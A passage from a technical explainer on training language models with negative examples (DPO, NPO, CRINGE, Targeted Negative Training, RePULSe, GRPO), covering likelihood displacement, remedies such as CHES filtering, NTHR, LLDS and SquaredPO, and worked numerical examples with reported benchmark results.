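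The gradient raises log π(y⁺) and lowers log π(y⁻) with the same weight, β/(1 + R^β), where R is the factor by which training has increased the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. At the start of training, R is 1 and the weight is β/2. With β = 1, a tenfold improvement in the odds cuts the weight from 0.5 to 0.09, and the pair has little further influence. With β = 0.1, the same improvement lowers the weight only from 0.050 to 0.044. The researchers found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

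However, the weight depends only on how far the odds have moved, not on how likely the rejected response is. A rejected response the model would almost never write gets the same starting weight as one it writes constantly. If both responses become less likely by the same factor, the odds do not change, so the weight does not drop.

DPO also gives every token in the rejected response the same weight, including tokens that didn't make the response worse. *GAW-PO* (2026) instead gives each rejected token its own weight between 0 and 1. Setting all the weights to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

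Negative preference optimization (NPO) removes the preferred response altogether. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, treat each text to be unlearned as a rejected response with no partner, and minimise

(2/β) log(1 + (π(y)/π_ref(y))^β).

Its gradient is that of log π(y) multiplied by

2π^β/(π^β + π_ref^β).

This weight is 1 at the start and approaches zero as the response becomes much less likely than it was under the reference model. How quickly it does so depends on β:

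| Probability relative to the start | Weight with β = 1 | Weight with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One half | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| One tenth | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| One hundredth | 0.02 | 0.77 |

For a single token, a small β makes NPO nearly the same as the plain negative gradient, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that the two coincide as β approaches zero. They can still differ on long responses, whose probabilities can fall much further. If each token in a 100-token answer becomes half as likely, the answer's probability falls by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, and even with β = 0.1, NPO's weight on the gradient is about 0.002.

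NPO's first step against Melbourne is the same as the plain gradient step, so it lowers Melbourne's logit by the same 0.92 and does the same damage to Canberra. NPO's weight depends on how far the unwanted output's probability has fallen since training began, so it doesn't protect a model that already gave that output little probability. NPO helps later, because its push fades as the error disappears, which slows divergence in long training. The plain gradient keeps pushing at almost constant strength even after the error has gone.

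These weights describe only the negative update, but in DPO and reinforcement learning a positive update acts at the same time. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues collected the finished model's responses to prompts it had not trained on. They then measured, at earlier points in training, whether each update would make those responses more or less likely.

NPO has no positive part, and its negative updates moved the model towards its eventual responses throughout training. With DPO, on prompts like those in training, most of this movement came from the positive part, and the negative part had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, DPO's negative part first moved the model away from its eventual responses and later towards them, while the positive part did the reverse. In PPO and GRPO, the negative updates mainly offset the positive ones. Calculations for a negative example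 in isolation are therefore a better guide to a whole training run with NPO than to one with DPO, PPO or GRPO.

### Choosing what should rise instead

None of the purely negative losses specifies a replacement for the unwanted output. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, filled the gap with the model's own next-best guess. For each token in a negative example, their method samples an alternative from the model's k most likely tokens, excluding the unwanted one, and minimises

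log(1 + exp(z(unwanted) − z(alternative))).

A gradient step lowers the unwanted token's logit, raises the alternative's by the same amount, and leaves the other logits unchanged. The amount is the unwanted token's share of the two tokens' combined probability. If Sydney is unwanted and the method samples Canberra, Sydney's logit falls by 0.70/0.90 = 0.78 and Canberra's rises by the same amount. If Melbourne is unwanted, the method will usually sample Sydney and train the model towards another error, though by only 0.08/0.78 = 0.10. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a model good enough to supply reasonable alternatives.

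They fine-tuned a chatbot with 400 million parameters to avoid toxic replies and, separately, to avoid contradicting itself. They also tried a second round of training that added the chatbot's own replies, which a classifier had labelled as good or bad. They scored the toxicity results with the same classifier that had labelled the replies, but used other classifiers to score the contradiction results.

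| Training | Replies rated safe | Replies rated consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The 99.9% figure calls for some caution because the classifier used to measure it also labelled the training data for the second round. But CRINGE also did better when checked with a separate toxicity detector, and the one-round result doesn't have this problem. In ordinary conversation, the chatbot's replies matched human ones about as well as before.

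Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, specify the whole distribution that training should reach. They take the original model's probabilities, set the unwanted token's to zero, and divide the rest by their sum so that they add up to one. With Sydney removed, the target is Canberra 0.67, Melbourne 0.27 and Perth 0.07. Sampling from the original model and discarding every answer of Sydney would give the same proportions. This target is the closest to the original of all distributions that exclude the unwanted token, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the old.

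The target matters most when the error is already unlikely. With Melbourne removed, Canberra should rise slightly, from 0.20 to 0.20/0.92 = 0.22, but the plain negative gradient lowered it to 0.14. Developers can also remove errors in any order and get the same result. Removing Sydney and Melbourne in either order gives Canberra 0.91 and Perth 0.09.

In its simplest form, Targeted Negative Training moves each logit by η times the gap between the target probability and the current one. The first step is identical to the unlikelihood step, lowering Sydney's logit by 0.70 and raising Canberra's by 0.47. The methods differ from the second step on, because unlikelihood divides each further gain according to the current probabilities, while Targeted Negative Training keeps a target based on the original ones. After five unlikelihood steps, Canberra has a probability of 0.74 and Melbourne 0.12,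 so their ratio has grown from 2.5:1 to about 6:1. Targeted Negative Training would eventually return the ratio to 2.5:1.

Whether that is better depends on which answer the model originally ranked second. In this example, unlikelihood gives the right answer more probability than the "minimal" correction does. If Melbourne, also a wrong answer, had started ahead of Canberra, unlikelihood would have widened its lead. Targeted Negative Training preserves the original model's relative probabilities for the remaining answers, right or wrong.

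Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi tested the method on T5, a model with 220 million parameters. In one task, T5 summarised news articles, and an automated check found invented details in 21% of its summaries. In the other, it replied to online comments, and a classifier found toxic language in 8.2% of the replies. The researchers marked the offending tokens in the model's own outputs and trained against them. They compared their method with two older losses, the plain negative gradient and unlikelihood, each combined with ordinary training on the acceptable tokens. Without that ordinary training, the older losses made the model's text disfluent within a few steps.

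They plotted how similar the new outputs were to the old ones against how much unwanted content remained, to compare the methods at every level of correction. On summaries, the area under this curve was 55.5 for the new methods and 44.6 for the older ones. On comments, it was 73.9 for the new methods and 32.9 for the older ones. The next table shows the models after training had removed at least three quarters of the unwanted content. Similarity is a BLEU score, which measures overlapping word sequences and reaches 100 for identical outputs.

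| Task and method | Unwanted content left | Similarity to original outputs | Word repeats | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: original model | 21.3% | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| Summaries: plain negative gradient | 3.1% | 32.8 | 1,297 | 92 |
| Summaries: unlikelihood | 3.4% | 50.3 | 127 | 324 |
| Summaries: Targeted Negative Training | 3.7% | 49.2 | 99 | 67 |
| Comments: original model | 8.2% | 100 | 16 | 4 |
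| Comments: plain negative gradient | 1.8% | 13.6 | 287 | 136 |
| Comments: unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 23 | 1,122 |
| Comments: Targeted Negative Training | 1.0% | 60.2 | 21 | 3 |

On summaries, the new method kept the outputs no closer to the originals than unlikelihood did at this level of correction, but it introduced fewer glitches. On comments, it was clearly better on both measures. Two versions of the method differed from the older methods only in how they treated the unwanted tokens. On comments, these versions eliminated nearly all the stray question marks, but their similarity scores were 33.8 and 39.2, close to unlikelihood's 37.1. Only versions that also trained the model to match the original model's full distribution at every acceptable token scored 56 to 61. Giving the model a definite target for the unwanted tokens therefore seems to have prevented the glitches, while most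 of the gain in similarity seems to have come from matching the original model on the acceptable ones.

The advantage was smaller on a one-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM 2. Targeted Negative Training gave the better balance when removing up to half of the invented details, but removing more was difficult with this method. The older methods could remove more, but they produced many more glitches. Targeted Negative Training also needs the original model in memory during training, and a person or an automated system has to mark individual tokens as unwanted. Any token left unmarked can become more common, as when Melbourne's probability rises from 0.08 to 0.27.

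### Errors too rare to sample

All these objectives require an example of an error before they can push it down. In reinforcement learning, the examples come from the model's own samples, so training will hardly ever directly push down an output that appears once in a million answers. As training succeeds, the remaining errors become rarer and are pushed down less often. A widely used chatbot may still produce a one-in-a-million output many times a day.

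RePULSe, a method from Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, searches for these outputs during training. It begins by defining a distribution that favours outputs with low reward but still takes account of how likely the model is to produce them:

σ(y) ∝ p(y) exp(−βr(y)),

where r(y) is the reward and σ now stands for this distribution. Suppose that an insult has a probability of 0.001 and a reward of −10, while everything else has a reward of zero. With β = 1, the insult's share of the new distribution is about 96%.

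There are too many possible outputs to sample from such a distribution exactly, so RePULSe trains a second language model to approximate it. At each step, the second model proposes bad outputs, and importance weighting corrects for the difference between its proposals and the intended distribution. RePULSe then applies two updates to the main model, ordinary reinforcement learning on that model's own samples and the plain negative gradient on the bad outputs. Because the intended distribution depends on the main model's current probabilities, it shifts toward other errors as the first ones disappear.

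The researchers first tested this in a setting where they could calculate the result exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a small older model, to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and added up the probability of every completion that contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. PPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, lowered this total quickly at first but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and ended with a far lower total than either, with almost the same average reward.

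They then used two more realistic models, SmolLM with 135 million parameters and Llama 3.2 with one billion, and 20,000 prompts that included attempts to provoke bad answers. An output counted as bad if a separate reward model scored it below a strict threshold. Every method could draw the same total number of samples. RePULSe used half of its samples for its search, so its main model received half as many updates, but it still balanced average performance against the frequency of bad outputs better than the other methods did. With SmolLM, this advantage appeared only where bad outputs were already rare. RePULSe also seemed to resist an automated attack that adds a misleading string of tokens to the prompt, but that test used only ten prompts.

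Part of RePULSe's gain must come from the second model, because RePULSe also did better than a version that looked for bad outputs among the main model's own samples. The gain depends, too, on training the main model until further updates almost stop helping. When the researchers weakened the penalty for departing from the original model, training took longer to settle, and RePULSe fell well behind standard methods that had received twice as many updates.

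Larger models could make the search harder. Both test models were far smaller than those in public use, and a well-trained model produces few bad outputs for the second model to learn from. The second model is also a risk, because RePULSe trains it to produce the outputs that developers want to eliminate. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues warn that a capable one could do serious harm if someone released or stole it.

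## Why can the right answer fall along with the wrong one?

In DPO, the preferred response often becomes less likely along with the rejected one. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities. Suppose training lowers the probability of the right answer, Canberra, from 0.20 to 0.10 and that of the wrong answer, Melbourne, from 0.08 to 0.01. The loss improves because Canberra goes from 2.5 times as likely as Melbourne to ten times as likely, even though the model now gives the right answer half as often.

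Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as training that reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are about as good, such as "It's Canberra" in place of "Canberra", and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as "Sydney". In mathematics, where few answers are correct, almost any displacement is catastrophic, which may be why several groups have found that DPO lowers mathematics scores.

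### One prompt and one token

Earlier work attributed displacement to interference between training examples, responses with many tokens, models that were too small, or the SFT stage that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur without any of these. They used prompts that present a statement and ask the model whether it would say it. After a short SFT stage, they chose one prompt at random and ran 100 steps of DPO on it, with one token preferred and another rejected. They did this ten times for each pair of tokens, with a different prompt each time, and left out runs in which the loss did not fall steadily.

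| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Similar tokens that gained | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Yes, yes | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Yes, yes | none notable |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, No | yes, Yeah |
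| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, Yes | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

When a word loses probability, the same word can appear among the tokens that gain it, because the version with a space in front is a separate token. The falls in the preferred token's probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. Each is the largest drop between any two points in training, so the token may have recovered some of its probability by the end.

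When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to other spellings of the preferred word, which does no harm. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to the opposite answer. Training OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" to almost zero and made "Yes" much more likely. Results were similar without the SFT stage, and with IPO, another loss that depends only on the gap.

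The squeezing effect, in which a push against one token moves probability to the most likely one, cannot explain these results alone. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stays fixed and both responses are single tokens, the preferred token never loses probability. The push towards it outweighs the squeezing, as in the earlier calculation that pushed Melbourne down and Canberra up. Ren attributes squeezing in DPO to differences in the preceding text once two responses diverge, but single-token responses share the same preceding text. The remaining candidate is the hidden embedding, which changes during training because the model's layers compute it.

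### How a moving embedding lowers the preferred token

Take a model with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors. The hidden embedding starts at (−1, 2), and each token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the token's unembedding. A training step should make "No" more likely relative to "Never". The gap between their log-probabilities equals the gap between their logits, which grows fastest when the hidden embedding moves along the difference between their unembeddings:

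(−1, 1) − (−2, 0) = (1, 1).

One such step moves the hidden embedding to (0, 3).

| Token | Unembedding | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1) | 3 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.49 |
| Never | (−2, 0) | 2 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.49 |

The step lowered the loss because it made "No" 20 times as likely as "Never", up from 2.7 times. But "No" also lost probability, and "Yes" is now as likely as "No". A second step would leave "No" at 0.12 and "Yes" at 0.88.

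The unembeddings of "No" and "Never" both point to the left. Subtracting one from the other leaves a direction that points to the right, as the unembedding of "Yes" does. If u(z) is the unembedding of token z, the step changes that token's logit by

u(z) · (u(No) − u(Never)).

The dot product of a token's unembedding with the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" is 2 for "Yes". For "No" it is 0, because the squared length of its unembedding and its dot product with the unembedding of "Never" are both 2. The more closely the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens align, the less the step raises the preferred token. The step instead raises other tokens whose unembeddings point along the difference. Because unembeddings partly encode meaning, these tokens can include words that mean the opposite of the preferred one.

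The example uses one large step. With many small steps, the probability of "No" would first rise to 0.69, while "Never" lost more than "Yes" gained, and then fall. The example also holds the unembeddings fixed. A real update changes them too, which pushes the preferred token's probability up, and in Razin and colleagues' analysis this effect grows with the squared length of the hidden embedding. The geometry therefore shows how the preferred token's probability can fall, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In the example, the difference between the two unembeddings is entirely at right angles to the unembedding of "No". The researchers found a similar pattern in real models. For every pair in their main experiment, the difference had a larger component at right angles to the preferred token's unembedding than along it.

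### A similarity score for whole responses

In a longer response, the model computes a new hidden embedding at every position. Razin and colleagues show that the preferred response then tends to fall further when its hidden embeddings align with those of the rejected response. They turn this into a centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

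CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²,

where ‖H⁺‖ is the length of H⁺. The dot product estimates how strongly the push against the rejected response also lowers the preferred one, and the squared length estimates how strongly the push towards the preferred response raises it. If H⁺ is (2, 1), a rejected response with H⁻ = (3, 1) scores 7 − 5 = 2, while one with H⁻ = (1, −1) scores 1 − 5 = −4. The pair with the higher score is the riskier one to train on.

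In the full theoretical expression, each product of two hidden embeddings has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions at the two positions. CHES simplifies this by setting every coefficient to 1. On average, more than 69% of the original coefficients were positive.

To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in two preference datasets, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the higher a group's scores, the more probability its preferred responses lost, without exception. In the groups with the lowest scores, the preferred responses gained probability. Two simpler measures, the number of edits that turn one response into the other and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

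CHES is biased towards pairs with long rejected responses. In current models, nearly all hidden embeddings have positive dot products with one another, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. The researchers filtered data with a version that corrects for the lengths of both responses.

### Training a model to refuse more, and getting fewer refusals

The same paper tested whether displacement can undo safety training. The researchers tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. They used 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and kept 15% for evaluation. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked each as a refusal or not. A refusal always counted as better than an answer, and a reward model broke ties.

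Because the models already refused often, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. For these prompts, DPO was trying to make one refusal more likely and a similar one less likely, as with "No" and "Never". Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on the held-out prompts were similar. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety cannot explain the result.

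The researchers then trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, which were mostly pairs of one refusal and one answer. This prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. One pass through so few pairs involves far fewer updates, which by itself limits the damage but does not explain why refusals increased. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

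Training on a separate set of pairs, each with one refusal and one answer from a wide range of models, caused no displacement either, though the learning rate was lower. The practical lesson is to choose pairs whose responses differ in the respect that matters. Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement usually does this much harm. DPO has made many models better at following instructions, so much of the displacement in that setting is probably benign. The researchers did not test whether CHES filtering helps there.

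### When two gradients move both responses together

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, reach a more general condition without looking inside the model. Let g⁺ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability with respect to all the parameters, and g⁻ the gradient for the rejected response. A DPO step moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻. To a first approximation,

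change in log π(y⁺) = C(‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻)

change in log π(y⁻) = C(g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²),

where C is the learning rate multiplied by DPO's weight for that pair. The dot product appears in both lines, so neither response moves independently of the other. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. The gap between the log-probabilities changes by C‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative, but the individual changes can go three ways:

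- If the dot product is smaller than both squared lengths, the preferred response rises and the rejected one falls.
- If it exceeds ‖g⁺‖² but not ‖g⁻‖², both fall.
- If it exceeds ‖g⁻‖² but not ‖g⁺‖², both rise.

Suppose g⁺ has length 1, g⁻ has length 2, and the angle between them is 45 degrees. Their dot product is 1.41, so the preferred log-probability changes by −0.41C and the rejected one by −2.59C. With these lengths, the preferred log-probability falls at any angle below 60 degrees. Both fall here because the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer. Responses that share many tokens tend to have aligned gradients, and Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often had the longer one.

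The CHES score is a simplified form of g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁺‖² that counts only changes to the unembeddings and sets the coefficients to one.

Training can also raise the probability of both responses, which matters if the rejected one is harmful. When Yuan and colleagues trained two models on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the log-probabilities of both responses tended to fall in Llama-3 8B but rise in Mistral 7B. In the Mistral run, DPO made the rejected summaries more likely, but the log-probabilities of the preferred ones rose faster.

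This also means that giving the preferred response more weight, as an SFT term does, can raise the probability of the rejected one. In the numerical example, doubling the weight on g⁺ changes the preferred log-probability by +0.59C and the rejected one by −1.17C, as intended. Tripling it changes them by +1.59C and +0.24C, so both rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each gradient by its norm instead. To a first approximation, the preferred log-probability then cannot fall and the rejected one cannot rise, although neither changes much if the gradients are nearly parallel.

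### Correct answers that barely gain in GRPO

On-policy training does not remove the problem. GRPO, an on-policy method, compares each answer with a group of answers sampled for the same question. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, show that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, GRPO amounts to a preference update between the group of correct answers and the group of wrong ones. If a share p of the answers is correct, each correct answer has a weight of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one a weight of √(p/(1 − p)). With seven correct answers out of eight, the weights are 0.38 and 2.65. The two groups have equal total weight, so the single wrong answer has seven times the weight of each correct one.

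Deng and colleagues had small models answer mathematics problems eight times each and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. For each problem, they applied one GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answers. On many problems, the correct answers became less likely in a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and hardly more likely in two Qwen models. The researchers call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the updates against wrong answers, the log-probability of the correct answers rose much more on most of the affected problems, often several times as much.

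Removing all of those updates is not the solution, because they made the correct answers more likely on some problems, and training without them lowered one model's average benchmark score from 41.1% to 39.8%.

The right answer became less likely mostly because of wrong answers that were nearly right. One problem asks how many prime numbers below 30 are odd, and the answer is nine. A wrong response listed the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stopped at 27, so it missed 29 and answered eight. GRPO penalises every token of that response equally, including the correct list of primes, which also appears in the correct responses. Some other penalised responses had the right answer in the wrong format.

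The researchers' fix, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), scores each token of a wrong response by how much penalizing it would lower the likelihood of the correct responses. The score combines the similarity of the hidden embeddings and of the model's prediction errors. Training then weakens or removes the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold. In the tests with a single update, this increased the correct responses' likelihood gains on every problem, while sparing the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only modestly.

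The effect on accuracy was smaller. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and training problems | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 19.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |
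| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

Every average score rose with NTHR, but some of the benchmarks are small. The largest average gain, 2.4 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, depends on a rise of 12.5 points on AMC, which is only five questions. That model did slightly worse with NTHR on MATH500 and on Olympiad problems. The evidence that NTHR protects correct answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes models better at mathematics.

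### Search agents

Displacement does more damage when a model answers questions with a search engine. Such a model writes a query, reads the results, and either searches again or answers. GRPO training in this setting often collapses, with the reward dropping to zero. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trace the collapse to displacement and describe three phases. At first, rewards rise but the probability of correct responses does not. Between about steps 60 and 120 of one run, that probability declined slowly while rewards kept rising. After step 120 it dropped sharply, the gradients became very large and training failed. In tests of single updates from this last phase on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, correct responses became less likely for more than half of the questions.

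One cause is that wrong responses increasingly begin with a good search. By step 140, the first query in about 60% of wrong responses retrieved the same documents as a query from a correct response. GRPO still penalised those queries, because it scores the response as a whole. The other cause is the search results, which are text the model would not have written. The model gives lower probabilities to whatever it writes after them. According to the researchers' analysis, penalising an improbable wrong response lowers the probability of correct ones more, so each fall in probability makes the next one larger.

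The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty to the loss for responses that scored at least the group average. It compares the model with its version before the update. If a part of the response, such as a query, has become less likely overall, the penalty is the total fall in log-probability over those of its tokens that became less likely. Otherwise there is no penalty. Without LLDS, a 3-billion-parameter model collapsed at around training step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to around step 220, and with a weight of 0.2 the model was still training normally at step 500.

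The next table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over seven question-answering datasets.

| Qwen2.5 model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| 3B instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| 7B base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| 7B instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |

The 3-billion-parameter base model tended to search only once. A version of LLDS that protects the final answer less than the earlier steps raised its score to 44.0%. The GRPO scores come from the best point before each collapse, so the comparison doesn't inflate the benefit by using collapsed models. But they come from an earlier project's runs, which allowed one more round of searching, and part of the gain must come from the longer training that stability made possible. The penalty also keeps the model close to its previous version, which might stabilise training even if displacement were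 only a symptom. Deng and colleagues tested only search, so we don't know whether LLDS helps agents that use other tools.

### What the remedies constrain

CHES filtering removes examples from the training data and leaves the loss unchanged. It needs only one pass of the model over the dataset, but it can discard most of the examples. It also doesn't help when the probability of a correct answer rises too little, an objection that Deng and colleagues raise in proposing NTHR.

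An SFT term always raises the probability of the preferred or correct response, while LLDS acts on that probability only after it has fallen. NTHR instead limits how much training lowers the probability of particular tokens in wrong responses.

Gradient gating, from Mouiche and Bahi, limits the push on a whole rejected response. The method multiplies the rejected part of the DPO loss by

g = σ(50(s − 0.10)),

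where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens. The gate g is close to one when s is well above 0.10 and falls to 0.007 as s approaches zero. Another version uses a low percentile of the token probabilities, so that a few very unlikely tokens can partly close the gate.

Mouiche and Bahi compared gating with three other changes to DPO on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term equally for all pairs. IPO trains towards a fixed gap instead of one that keeps growing. Cal-DPO ties the change in each response's probability to a fixed target. All the figures are changes in log-probability.

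| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | +8.5 to +8.9 | +1.2 to +1.3 | −1.4 to −3.9 |

The methods with the widest gaps did the most damage, so the gap is a poor measure of whether preference training has gone well. IPO and gated DPO widened it by about the same amount, but preferred responses became less likely under IPO and more likely under gated DPO. Cal-DPO did nearly as well as gated DPO even though it does not adjust for how improbable the rejected response has become, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from limiting the growth of the gap. Adding a gate to Cal-DPO raised the gain for preferred responses to between 1.5 and 1.6.

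How well gating works depends on its threshold. When the researchers combined it with extra SFT on the rejected responses and set the threshold to 0.03, the gate barely acted on the Pythia model, and preferred responses fell by 5.4. The gate also does not account for similarity. In the No and Never example, "Never" starts at 0.24, so the gate would be almost fully open and one large step would do the same harm as before. With small steps, the gate would begin to close as "Never" fell below 0.10, while "No" was still at 0.67. The update would then gradually become ordinary SFT towards "No".

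Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let t be a response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. DPO's penalty averages the function f(t) = t ln t over all possible responses. They prove that the same training loss also follows from a penalty that counts only the responses in the dataset, which leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unconstrained. For a response in the dataset, this narrower penalty is smallest where f is lowest, at t = 0.37. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best solution lowers both the preferred and the rejected response to at most 37% of their original probability.

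The SquaredPO paper calls a function displacement-resistant if its minimum lies at t = 1 or above. SquaredPO uses f(t) = (ln t)²/2, which has its minimum at exactly 1. This divides DPO's β by t for each response. If a preferred response falls to half its probability under the reference model, its β doubles, which strengthens the pull back towards that model.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries with the original model's. They also tested χPO, an earlier variant of DPO that uses a different divergence.

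| Epochs of training | Wins with DPO | Wins with χPO | Wins with SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the deterioration that DPO caused, but its summaries were hardly better than the original model's, with a win rate of 51%. The researchers used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so its best performance may be higher. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with only 4.2% under SquaredPO. Preferred responses still became less likely on average under SquaredPO, though by much less than under DPO. This is consistent with the theory, which proves that a displacement-resistant function is necessary to prevent displacement but not that it is sufficient.

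## Can a model improve by being penalised for its mistakes alone?

When Deng and colleagues removed the updates against wrong answers from GRPO, one model's average score fell. Zhu and colleagues removed each kind of update in turn. When they removed the updates towards right answers, the model trained only on its own mistakes, and its mathematics scores rose almost as much as under ordinary reinforcement learning.

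### Training on half of the answers

The experiment used 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program gave right answers a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. Negative-only training used only the wrong answers, making them less likely, and positive-only training used only the right ones, making them more likely. Both therefore used fewer answers per batch than PPO and GRPO.

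The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. When k is large, pass@k can move in the opposite direction to pass@1. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 25.5%, but its pass@256 is 96%, because 256 attempts will usually include a success on the second problem. If training changes the two success rates to 95% and 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 47.5% and pass@256 falls to 51%.

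The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and two sets of contest problems. The weighted variant in the last row trains on both right and wrong answers but multiplies the reward for right ones by 0.1.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
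| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

With a single sample, negative-only training came within one point of GRPO on all three tests. With 256 samples, it matched or beat the untrained model, while positive-only training scored 5.7 points below the untrained model on MATH, having already fallen behind it at four samples. The differences at 256 samples on the contest problems deserve less weight. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the negatively trained model's lead over the untrained one amounts to two of them.

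The comparison with PPO and GRPO is also slightly uneven, because those runs included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Zhu and colleagues left this penalty out of the positive-only and negative-only runs because both did better without it.

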